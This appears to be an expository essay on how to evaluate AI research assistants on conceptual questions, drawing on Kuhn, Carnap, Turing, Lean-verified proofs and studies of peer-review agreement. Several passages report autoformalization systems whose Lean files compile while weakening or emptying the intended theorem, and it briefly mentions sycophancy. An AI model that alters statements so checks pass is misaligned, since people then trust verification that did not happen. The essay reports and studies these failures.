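# Evaluating AI research assistants on problems that lack established methods

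## What makes a research problem lack an established method?

Researchers use AI systems, chiefly large language models (LLMs), for many parts of their work, and they can often check the results directly by running the code or testing the model's prediction in an experiment. Some research questions have no such check. Nobody can look up whether humans have free will, or run an experiment that settles what a fair election is, and the people who study such questions disagree about what an answer would look like. An AI system will still produce definitions, equations and arguments when asked, and these may look rigorous whether or not they make the question clearer. Evaluating a research assistant on these problems means judging whether its work makes the question clearer, without a known correct answer to compare it with.

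In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call these questions *conceptual*. Roughly, a question is conceptual if it has no realistically accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies. The possibility of progress matters as much as the lack of an accessible answer, because if arguments don't help, an assistant can do no useful work for a grader to evaluate.

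A problem can be hard and still have an established method. Their examples of questions that are *not* conceptual include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It was unsolved when they wrote in September 2025, but mathematicians agreed that a proof would settle it, and fourteen months later there was one. Finding out whether a given chemical causes cancer is also slow and expensive, but there is a known way to do it.

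Many problems mix the two sorts, as Cooper and colleagues illustrate with voting theory. Whether any voting rule can meet all the conditions on a given list is a mathematical question. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, for example, shows that no rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Which conditions a good voting rule should meet is a conceptual question, and so is whether a formal condition faithfully represents the intuitive idea behind it.

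One of their test items concerns approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. Its defenders hold that this lets people vote honestly, without strategy. Suppose Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If she feels sure that C will lose and fears that B may beat A, she should vote for A alone, although she approves of B almost as much. No theorem can establish whether that vote is honest until somebody decides what "honest" means. An assistant could do flawless mathematics on approval voting without addressing that decision, and a grader who checked only the mathematics would give it full marks.

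### Fields without a paradigm

Sometimes a whole field lacks an established method. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used the word *paradigm* for an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is striking enough to win lasting adherents and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and provides the standard for judging proposed solutions. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such shared standard.

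Kuhn's first example is optics before Newton. One school took light to be particles given off by bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye sent out. Each school treated the phenomena it explained best as the important ones, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left it for later. With no common body of belief, every author started again from the foundations and addressed rival schools as much as nature.

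Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century followed the same pattern, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. Kuhn argues that without a paradigm, all the facts seem about equally relevant, so people collect whichever are easiest to find and miss some that later turn out to matter. For example, hardly any early account of electricity mentions that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

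One group of early electrical researchers thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Their theory coped badly with the known facts of attraction and repulsion, so a judge in 1740 who scored theories by their fit with those facts would have had good reason to mark it down. But the idea of a fluid led several of them to try bottling it, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than any other argument to make his theory the field's first paradigm, and researchers then knew which experiments were worth doing. Much of the value of the fluid idea lay in the work it led to, which a judge could not have foreseen from reading the theory.

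Kuhn's electricians had plenty of experiments but didn't agree on which ones counted. Many conceptual questions are in a worse position because no experiment bears on them directly.

### Sorting research by how people check it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. He writes about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the division applies to research in any field.

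In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, there is a clear measurement, and the main question is whether it improved. His example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. "Normal science" (Kuhn's phrase, which Carlsmith uses more broadly to cover biology, physics and mathematics) takes more judgment. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well conducted and whether a reading of the results fits the rest of the data. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering such questions, and he credits constant contact with experiment and formal methods such as proof. The record is worse where these are scarce. Economists, for instance, often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist.

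Conceptual research is work that has to be evaluated without either support. People think, argue and reach a view, but no later answer shows who was right. Carlsmith's central examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Futurism differs from the others because its questions do have factual answers, but they come too late to help someone judge the forecast today.

This definition depends on how work can be checked, not on how much talent it takes. Carlsmith notes that Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough but falls outside conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Ordinary laboratory science also involves a lot of conceptual thinking. Two groups may each get repeatable figures that disagree, for what they think is the same quantity, because one instrument is measuring something else.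 Realising this takes a conceptual insight, but a further experiment can then confirm it. The boundary also moves over time. Some speculation about how AI systems might deceive their trainers was purely theoretical when people first wrote it down, but researchers can now test parts of it on real models.

Carlsmith calls the human record of evaluating conceptual research "pretty weak" and points to disagreements that persist for generations. He also says that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about what counts as good work, such as a new argument or a forceful objection, even though they disagree about the answers to the big questions. If he is right, a grader has some basis for judging conceptual work even when the answer is disputed.

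*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places individual tasks, rather than whole kinds of research, on a scale from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. The scale comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent people may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies. Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy ones. For example, a program that searches an AI model for bad behaviour either runs or crashes, but somebody had to choose which behaviours to look for.

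A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do correctly even though hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for a bus. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard to supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. Physicists had a reasonable argument for it, since every other wave they knew travelled in something. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

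Adding judges helps when their errors vary, because the errors partly cancel. If the judges all lean the same way, adding more only increases confidence in the mistake. For example, a poll of eminent physicists in 1880 would have shown strong agreement that the aether existed.

### The contrast with machine-checked mathematics

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and nobody needed a panel of judges to determine whether they had succeeded.

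Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and researchers have since tried to find out how low the exponent can go. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and in November it released a proof that nothing lower is, which makes the exponent exactly 2.25.

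OpenAI stated and proved this result in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's small trusted core, the kernel, must accept every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that users also export their proofs and run them through separately written checkers, on the theory that a bug in one program is unlikely to recur in the others. These checks don't depend on reputation or style. Quanta Magazine described another 2026 result, in which 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The magazine reported that mathematicians were confident in the proof because it had been checked in Lean.

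The Riemann hypothesis shows how far the procedure can go. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that no paper accompanied it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code compiled, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that it proved the theorem stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted that the Mathlib statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

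That vetting is the one item on the list that no program could supply. Somebody has to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians mean, just as Cooper and colleagues asked whether a formal version of voting represents the idea. In the matrix multiplication case, the statement that Lean checked covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, but not ones that divide. Over infinite fields this omission doesn't matter, because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division leaves the exponent unchanged. Checking that the translation is faithful is usually a small part of the work in mathematics, and sometimes a theorem settles it, but on a conceptual question it can be nearly all of the work.

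Mathematicians can know that a machine-checked proof is correct before anyone has explained it to them, as they did with the Riemann proof. Shpilka (2026) explained October's matrix multiplication result within the month, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A correct proof is worth having even if nobody understands it, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a conceptual question, where better understanding is most of what people hope for.

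### What an assistant offers, and what one might measure

An AI assistant cannot give a verified answer to a conceptual question, but it can propose definitions, draw distinctions, raise objections and reframe the question. Any of these is a *conceptual contribution* if it makes a confused question clearer or easier to work on. In the case of Alice's ballot, an assistant might define an honest vote as one that never approves one candidate without also approving everyone the voter prefers to that candidate. By that definition, Alice is honest whether she votes for A alone or for A and B. The assistant might then object to its own definition, since Alice still had to guess how everyone else would vote, and sparing people that guesswork was supposed to be the attraction. This objection suggests a distinction between ballots that misstate a voter's preferences and ballots that depend on predictions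 about other voters. The assistant might then replace the original question with a better one, about how much a voter needs to know to vote well.

Anyone evaluating an AI research assistant has to choose between measuring the quality of its output, the ability of the model, and the effect on the researcher. Output quality is how good a particular answer is, such as a proposed definition. Ability is what the model does reliably over many questions. A single good answer shows little about ability if a person picked it from a hundred attempts, or if the answer was in the model's training data (*contamination*). The effect on the researcher, or *uplift*, is the difference between what the person achieves with the assistant and without it. These measures can diverge. A mistaken objection may lead a researcher to the right argument, while a polished answer that flatters the researcher's existing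 view (*sycophancy*) may make them more confident without improving their understanding.

How much a model's output should impress a reader also depends on what the reader knows about the model. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is so detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect could hardly have invented it, though a cleverer suspect could have. Pages of careful-looking definitions were once decent evidence that somebody had thought hard, because they took so long to write, but they are weaker evidence when a model can produce them in a minute.

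A few measurement terms recur in this literature. A *rubric* is a written list of the dimensions on which judges score an item, with the meaning of each score. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to do the scoring, often with a rubric. It is quick and cheap, and researchers usually test it by comparing its scores with those of human experts. *Inter-rater agreement* is how closely independent judges' scores of the same items match. When four people scored the objection about Alice from 0 to 1 for Cooper and colleagues, their overall ratings were close, between 0.27 and 0.35, but their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. A *correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 for how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such pattern. It ignores the level of the scores, so if one judge gives three essays 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them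 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though the judges gave every essay different scores.

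## What separates a formalization that clarifies from one that is empty?

To formalize an idea is to restate it in exact terms, usually those of mathematics or logic. For example, the definition of an honest vote allows Alice to approve A alone, or A and B, but not B alone. Anyone who disagrees has a specific verdict to dispute. An *empty* formalization looks just as exact, but it rules nothing out, settles no disputed case and supports no further work.

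Philosophers and social scientists had criteria for telling good definitions from bad ones long before language models could write definitions. These criteria overlap a good deal, and a reader can check some of them immediately.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, and explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explication starts informally, with examples that fix which use of a word is meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences, but not as it is used in "true friend".

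Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree. *Similarity* means that people can use the new concept for most of what they used the old one for. The two need not cover exactly the same things. Ordinary speakers had counted whales as fish, for example, and biologists gained by no longer doing so. *Exactness* means that the rules for using the concept belong to a clear framework, such as a logical or mathematical one. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept helps people state general laws, or connects their subject to theories that already work. *Simplicity* comes last, and is used to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

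His own account of confirmation is a good case to try them on. Scientists often say that data "confirm" a hypothesis, but Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that plausible assumptions about confirmation make every statement confirm every other. Two assumptions of this kind are that evidence for a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from it, and that a hypothesis is confirmed when something it implies turns out to be true. Take two unrelated statements, "it rained in Paris" and "the moon is made of cheese". The claim that both are true implies that it rained in Paris, so the rain confirms the joint claim. The joint claim also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so the rain confirms that too.

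Carnap separated two meanings of "confirm". P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence. The evidence confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is above some threshold, say 0.9, and *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. The principle about what follows from a hypothesis holds for absolute confirmation, while the one about successful predictions holds for incremental confirmation, leaving aside claims that were certain or impossible from the start. Neither meaning supports both principles, so the argument about the moon fails. These two short definitions explain how careful people had gone wrong.

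Peter Strawson objected that replacing one concept with another changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when people state them precisely. His reply is convincing for the concept of confirmation, because he could point to the two meanings that had caused the trouble. It is much less convincing when somebody replaces a hard word with an easy one and never shows what was wrong with the original question. On Carnap's approach, a concept also has no single correct replacement, only better and worse ones for a given purpose, so a grader cannot mark a proposed replacement against an answer key.

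### Criteria from political science and medical imaging

Political scientists argue constantly about what words such as "democracy" and "ideology" mean, and they have proposed at least 35 defining attributes for "ideology" alone. Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, offers eight criteria. A good concept is familiar (it fits existing usage), resonant (its name sticks), parsimonious, coherent and distinct from neighbouring concepts. It has depth, in that the things it covers share many further properties. It is also useful in theories and useful alongside the field's other concepts. Gerring treats these criteria as trade-offs, since a gain on one often means a loss on another. For example, "featherless biped" picks out human beings quite well, but it isn't what anybody means by "human".

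Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained of concepts "without negation", which apply to everything because nobody has said what they don't apply to. One of his examples was the group theory of politics, whose theorists never explained what a group was *not*, so no researcher could come across a non-group. Empirical researchers who followed the theory used narrower, everyday ideas of a group, so their findings had little to do with the theory. Sartori also criticized colleagues who spoke of "variables" and "degrees" without measuring anything or planning to. He argued that calling something a variable doesn't make it one, and that people have to form a concept before they can measure it.

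The most recent of these lists comes from medical imaging. Software that reconstructs a scan can score very well on pixel-by-pixel similarity to a reference image while suppressing details that a doctor needs. In *Beyond Algorithms*, Anastasio (2026) wants reviewers to give credit for work that changes the problem, such as redefining image quality as how well people can make decisions from the image, which he distinguishes from improving an algorithm to raise its score. His checklist has six questions: whether a study reframes the research question, makes hidden assumptions explicit, introduces different measures of success, applies across many methods, opens new lines of inquiry, and influences how the field works.

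| What the criterion asks | Carnap | Gerring | Anastasio | When a judge can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear what the concept covers? | exactness | coherence, differentiation | explicit assumptions | on reading |
| Does it fit the idea people started with? | similarity | familiarity | no direct counterpart | on reading, with test cases |
| Is it economical? | simplicity | parsimony | no direct counterpart | on reading |
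| Does it help further work? | fruitfulness | theoretical and field utility | new lines of inquiry, influence on practice | partly on reading, mostly later |

The lists overlap most on clear boundaries and usefulness. Howie and Bagnall (2020) thought researchers lacked agreed criteria and set out to supply them. Their list also includes both, which they call differentiation and "epistemic utility". Anastasio has no criterion for fit with the old concept, which makes sense because he is looking for work that changes the question.

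A judge can assess part of a new definition's usefulness right away. The definition may already settle an existing dispute, and the judge can check this without waiting to see whether it gets cited.

### Turing's analysis of computation

Mathematicians in the 1920s had a rough idea of an *effective procedure*, a method that somebody could follow mechanically, without insight. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asked for an effective procedure to determine whether any statement in a standard system of logic is provable. The rough idea was enough to recognise such a procedure if somebody found one, but not to prove that none existed, because that proof would have to cover every possible procedure.

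Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) began with a person calculating on squared paper. Turing argued that this person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many states of mind, and take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Any calculation can therefore be broken into small steps: read a symbol, write a symbol, move along the paper, change state. A *Turing machine* is a finite table of such steps, and Turing proposed that a procedure is effective exactly when one of these machines can carry it out.

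That definition let him prove that some questions have no effective procedure. The best-known example today, a later simplification, is the question of whether a machine ever stops. Suppose a machine H could always determine, from the table of any other machine, whether that machine would stop when given its own table as input. We could then build a machine D that runs H on whatever table it is given, runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own table, D would stop only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to turn questions about what a machine will do into statements of logic. A procedure for deciding which statements are provable would therefore settle questions that no machine can settle, so no such procedure exists.

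Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier, using a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Turing proved that his definition and Church's cover the same functions, and a third definition, by Kurt Gödel, also turned out to match. Since the three men started from different ideas and agreed on which functions are computable, there is some reason to think that they found this boundary rather than invented it.

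### An invented theory of understanding

Suppose now that somebody asks an AI assistant what it is for a system to understand something, and the assistant replies with a formula:

*U* = *aC* + *bI* + *cT*

*U* is the system's degree of understanding, *C* is its coherence, *I* is how well integrated its knowledge is, and *T* is its ability to transfer what it knows to new situations. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. The assistant adds a "Monotonicity Theorem", according to which understanding rises whenever one of the three quantities rises and the others stay the same. The proof is that if *C* increases by *d*, *U* increases by *ad*, which is positive, and the same argument works for *I* and *T*.

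The proof is correct. But the assistant hasn't explained how to measure any of the three quantities or how to choose the weights.

### Four tests for emptiness

The quickest way to test a formalization is to check whether it excludes anything. Turing's definition excludes methods that need infinitely many steps before giving an answer and methods that depend on a flash of inspiration. It also excludes most real numbers, because each machine is defined by a finite table, and all the finite tables can be listed one after another but the real numbers can't. No machine can print the digits of the numbers left over. The formula for *U* excludes nothing, and even a stone presumably has some *U*.

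A fair objection to this test is that temperature applies to every physical body, yet nobody thinks it is empty. Jackman, a critic of Sartori, similarly argued that some concepts, such as national wealth, are matters of degree and have no boundary. Mair (2008), in *Concepts and concept formation*, replied that it is still pointless to measure national wealth without knowing what it is. For a graded concept, a judge can ask whether it excludes any *ranking*. A thermometer can show that the bath is not hotter than the kettle. *U* can't rule out a ranking in this way, because changing its weights can reverse the order. Suppose one system has made-up scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on the three quantities and another has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first system wins by 0.66 to 0.44. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it loses by 0.38 to 0.64.

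A judge can also check whether the definition decides a disputed case. Turing's definition settled the decision problem. It also includes a function that Ackermann published in 1928, which anyone with enough patience could calculate by rule. That function falls outside the primitive recursive functions, an earlier class that had seemed a natural way to capture what people can calculate.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a three-way disagreement about what understanding requires. Some people think competent behaviour is enough, others look to how a system's internal states are organised, and others require a connection to perception and action. A language model that gives excellent cooking advice but has never tasted anything is one disputed case. To find its *U*, we would have to know whether never having tasted food lowers its *C*, *I* or *T*, which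 is the original dispute.

Another test is whether the theorem depends on what the concept means. If *U* is instead the quality of a soup, and *C*, *I* and *T* are the amounts of salt, pepper and thyme, the Monotonicity Theorem still holds, with the same proof, but its conclusion is false of soup because too much salt makes a soup worse. The theorem is about sums with positive weights, and the assistant gave no reason to think that understanding is such a sum. Turing's result does depend on the details of what programs can do. If they could repeat a step only a number of times fixed in advance, every program would stop, and it would be trivial to say which ones stop. This test needs some care, because mathematicians value theorems that apply to many different things, such as those of group theory, which hold for both rotations and card shuffles. But before using these theorems on rotations,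 someone has to show that rotations satisfy the assumptions, which takes knowledge of rotations.

A final test is to restate the formalization without symbols and see what is lost. The Monotonicity Theorem loses nothing, since it amounts to the remark that there is more understanding when there is more of what understanding consists of. Much of Turing's analysis can also be stated in plain English, but the proof about *all* procedures cannot, because it needs an exact account of what a procedure is.

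The informal part of Turing's work mattered as well. Gödel had found Church's definition unsatisfactory but accepted Turing's, even though the two are mathematically equivalent. Turing's argument about what a calculating person can do persuaded him. A judge who read only the formal part of each paper would have missed this difference.

A definition can be wrong without being empty. Suppose the assistant drops its formula and proposes instead that a student understands a topic in algebra if they can solve 80% of a set of problems whose wording and numbers they have never seen. This definition decides some cases, such as excluding the student who memorised last year's answers. Critics can also attack it, perhaps by pointing out that software with no understanding might pass, so if the definition is bad, people can find out. Its lack of a formula is not a defect. Carnap himself allowed that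 some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical replacement, and that a good comparison or classification may serve better.

### Why a proof checker does not help

Lean would accept the Monotonicity Theorem at once. A proof checker verifies that a conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions, but it can't check whether they capture the intended idea. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue more generally that correct methods do little to make up for a baseless assumption. One of their examples is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The statistics may be flawless, but there is no good reason to think that criminality shows in the face.

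Contradictory assumptions are a particular danger because they make every statement provable. Suppose that a set of axioms implies both that P is true and that P is false. Since P is true, "P is true or the moon is made of cheese" must also be true. But P is false, so the other half of that statement has to hold, and the moon is made of cheese. Similarly, if no case satisfies a theorem's conditions, the theorem holds whatever it concludes. "Every number that is greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" is true, and it remains true if "prime" is replaced with "not prime". Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true. The problem is rarely this obvious in practice, but a dozen axioms about agency or fairness can easily contain a conflict that nobody has noticed. One safeguard is to ask for a concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, since such an example shows that they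 don't contradict each other.

Small slips can have the same effect in ordinary mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval with both its endpoints) reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. One version is right. Another is false because it leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, and an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. The third is trivially true because it only requires that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which can be the same point. All three look plausible, and according to the paper, existing systems that translate mathematics into Lean accept all of them as valid output.

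### Vacuous and unfaithful statements from AI systems

People who build these translation systems have run into the problem repeatedly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists five ways in which a Lean file can compile (pass Lean's checks) without containing the intended theorem. In one of them, the file defined "congruent number", which means a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with fractional or whole-number sides, as `True`. After the developers added a guard against this, the system produced a correct definition for the same article but left out the theorem. In another case it stated only one direction of an "if and only if". Each guard stopped one kind of failure but not the next. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) prints its model's instructions, which call this mismatch between file and theorem the "#1 failure mode" and tell the model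 to leave a gap in the proof, marked by Lean's keyword `sorry`, rather than weaken the statement.

Some of the best-known early successes of AI in mathematics involved the same difficulty. In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle began using Lean to solve some of the many open problems that Paul Erdős left behind. The mathematical physicist John Baez noted that, for problem 480, it found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

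With problem 124, the fault was in the original text. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody noticed until Aristotle proved the weaker version within hours. In the Lean community thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, started by Nguyễn (2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone went crazy, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was correct.

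Problem 728 concerns numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Erdős wanted *a* and *b* each to be larger than some small fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* to exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, records that the problem as literally written was trivial. If *a* equals *n*, both products are *n*!*b*!, so the first divides the second however large *b* is. The corrected version also puts an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which rules out this solution for large *n*.

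The first AI solution to Erdős problem 728 settled one reading of a vague question, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that reading. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that participants in an online forum then worked out which version was the real problem, and that on January 5, 2026 a user named Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It could, and 728 became the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature.

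*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could see Lean's error messages and try again, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors made up 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures. Access to Lean's feedback raised the share that compiled much more than the agent's other tools did, but nearly half of the extra translations were not faithful. When a system keeps revising its code until it compiles, it sometimes changes the theorem.

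Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Lean-GAP*, using 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. GPT-5's output compiled for 44.1% of the exercises in one attempt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs on the same model but retries after errors, reached 95.5%. The share of files that an LLM judge rated faithful rose only from 45.1% to 51.2%, and the share it rated vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Lee and colleagues had not calibrated the judge against experts, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the exact figures. At least two people checked every statement in the released dataset and found this harder and slower than the translation.

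Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one of their original judges accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 in a single attempt. The two newer models produced 54 outputs that compiled but were still rejected, and a closer review found real translation errors in only 4 of them. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so the result warrants some caution, although the review had matched human reviewers well on earlier cases. Better models seem to be solving the problem of unfaithful translation, at least on textbook mathematics.

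Textbook mathematics is a favourable case, because mathematicians already agree on what the English sentence means. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a conceptual question. They had OpenAI's o3 model write structured definitions of two contested concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, that were precise enough to use for measurement. Such definitions can fail by leaving the scope unclear or by being so specific that they exclude cases that belong. In one condition the model worked from a single prompt, and in the other several agents reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts and revised the definition over several rounds. One human expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5.

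The elaborate version scored 1 for clarity on both concepts, while the single prompt scored 1 on hate-based rhetoric and 4 on digital empathy. Definitions that Agarwal and colleagues adapted from published human research scored 1 and 2, so the low scores don't show that the model was worse than people. With one judge per concept, the scores are also weak evidence about averages. But the simulated panel and the revisions, which produce a lot of impressive-looking material, did not improve clarity.

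### Formalisms that look empty at first

A formalization takes time to prove fruitful, so a judge who insists on fruitfulness may reject a good one. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and nobody could have foreseen that Claude Shannon would use it ninety years later to design switching circuits. The fluid theory of electricity similarly led to the Leyden jar.

However, Boole's algebra would have passed the tests above when it appeared in 1847, long before engineers used it in electronics. It separates valid inferences from invalid ones, so it excludes something, and a sceptical reader at the time could have tried it on arguments whose validity was already known. The tests only check whether a formalism does something, which is much easier to judge than how important it will become.

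The early calculus is a harder example because it seems to fail on consistency. The old method finds the slope of the curve *y* = *x*² by increasing *x* by a tiny amount *h*, dividing the change in *y* by *h* to get 2*x* + *h*, and then dropping the *h* to leave 2*x*. In 1734 George Berkeley pointed out that *h* cannot be zero when one divides by it but must be zero when one drops it. He was right, and mathematicians took until the nineteenth century to give the subject a sound foundation. Anyone who rejected every formalism containing a contradiction would have rejected one of the most useful ever devised. From the beginning, the calculus gave definite answers to particular problems, and the theory was worth repairing because people could check those answers against tangents and areas found by other means.

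An author can always claim that a formalism will prove useful later, and could say this of *U* as easily as of Boole's work. A judge can reasonably ask for more detail, such as which question the definition should make easier or what sort of theorem the author hopes to prove with it. Someone can then check later whether this happened, although tests that rely on later uptake have their own problems. Popularity is not quite what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, and Olteanu and colleagues warn that research communities can turn inward and develop their own terminology and sources. In such a field, a definition can be cited for years without making anything clearer.

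Waiting to see whether a formalism proves useful was also more practical when each one took its author months and there were few to track. An assistant can produce fifty in a morning, so someone has to choose which ones to track.

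## How far can expert judgment of research be trusted?

Conceptual questions have no answer key, so evaluators will usually ask experts to judge the answers. Scientists already do this on a large scale when they peer review papers and grant proposals, and several experiments have measured how well reviewers agree. Most of these experiments were in fields with data and proofs, so the reviewers had more to check than someone judging a purely conceptual answer would.

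### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had independent committees review the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, and 166 papers completed the process. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Agreement was especially low on which papers to accept, as the first committee accepted only 22 of the 44 papers that the second accepted.

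*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with about 77% by chance. So the committees shared some standard, but about half the conference programme depended on who reviewed which paper. They agreed least about which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

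Many of the splits involved borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the papers on which their committees had differed. In 48% of responses, the reviewer thought the paper could have gone either way, in 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

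Newer evidence comes from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ratings. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but fewer papers stood out from the rest, so the same disagreement affected more decisions.

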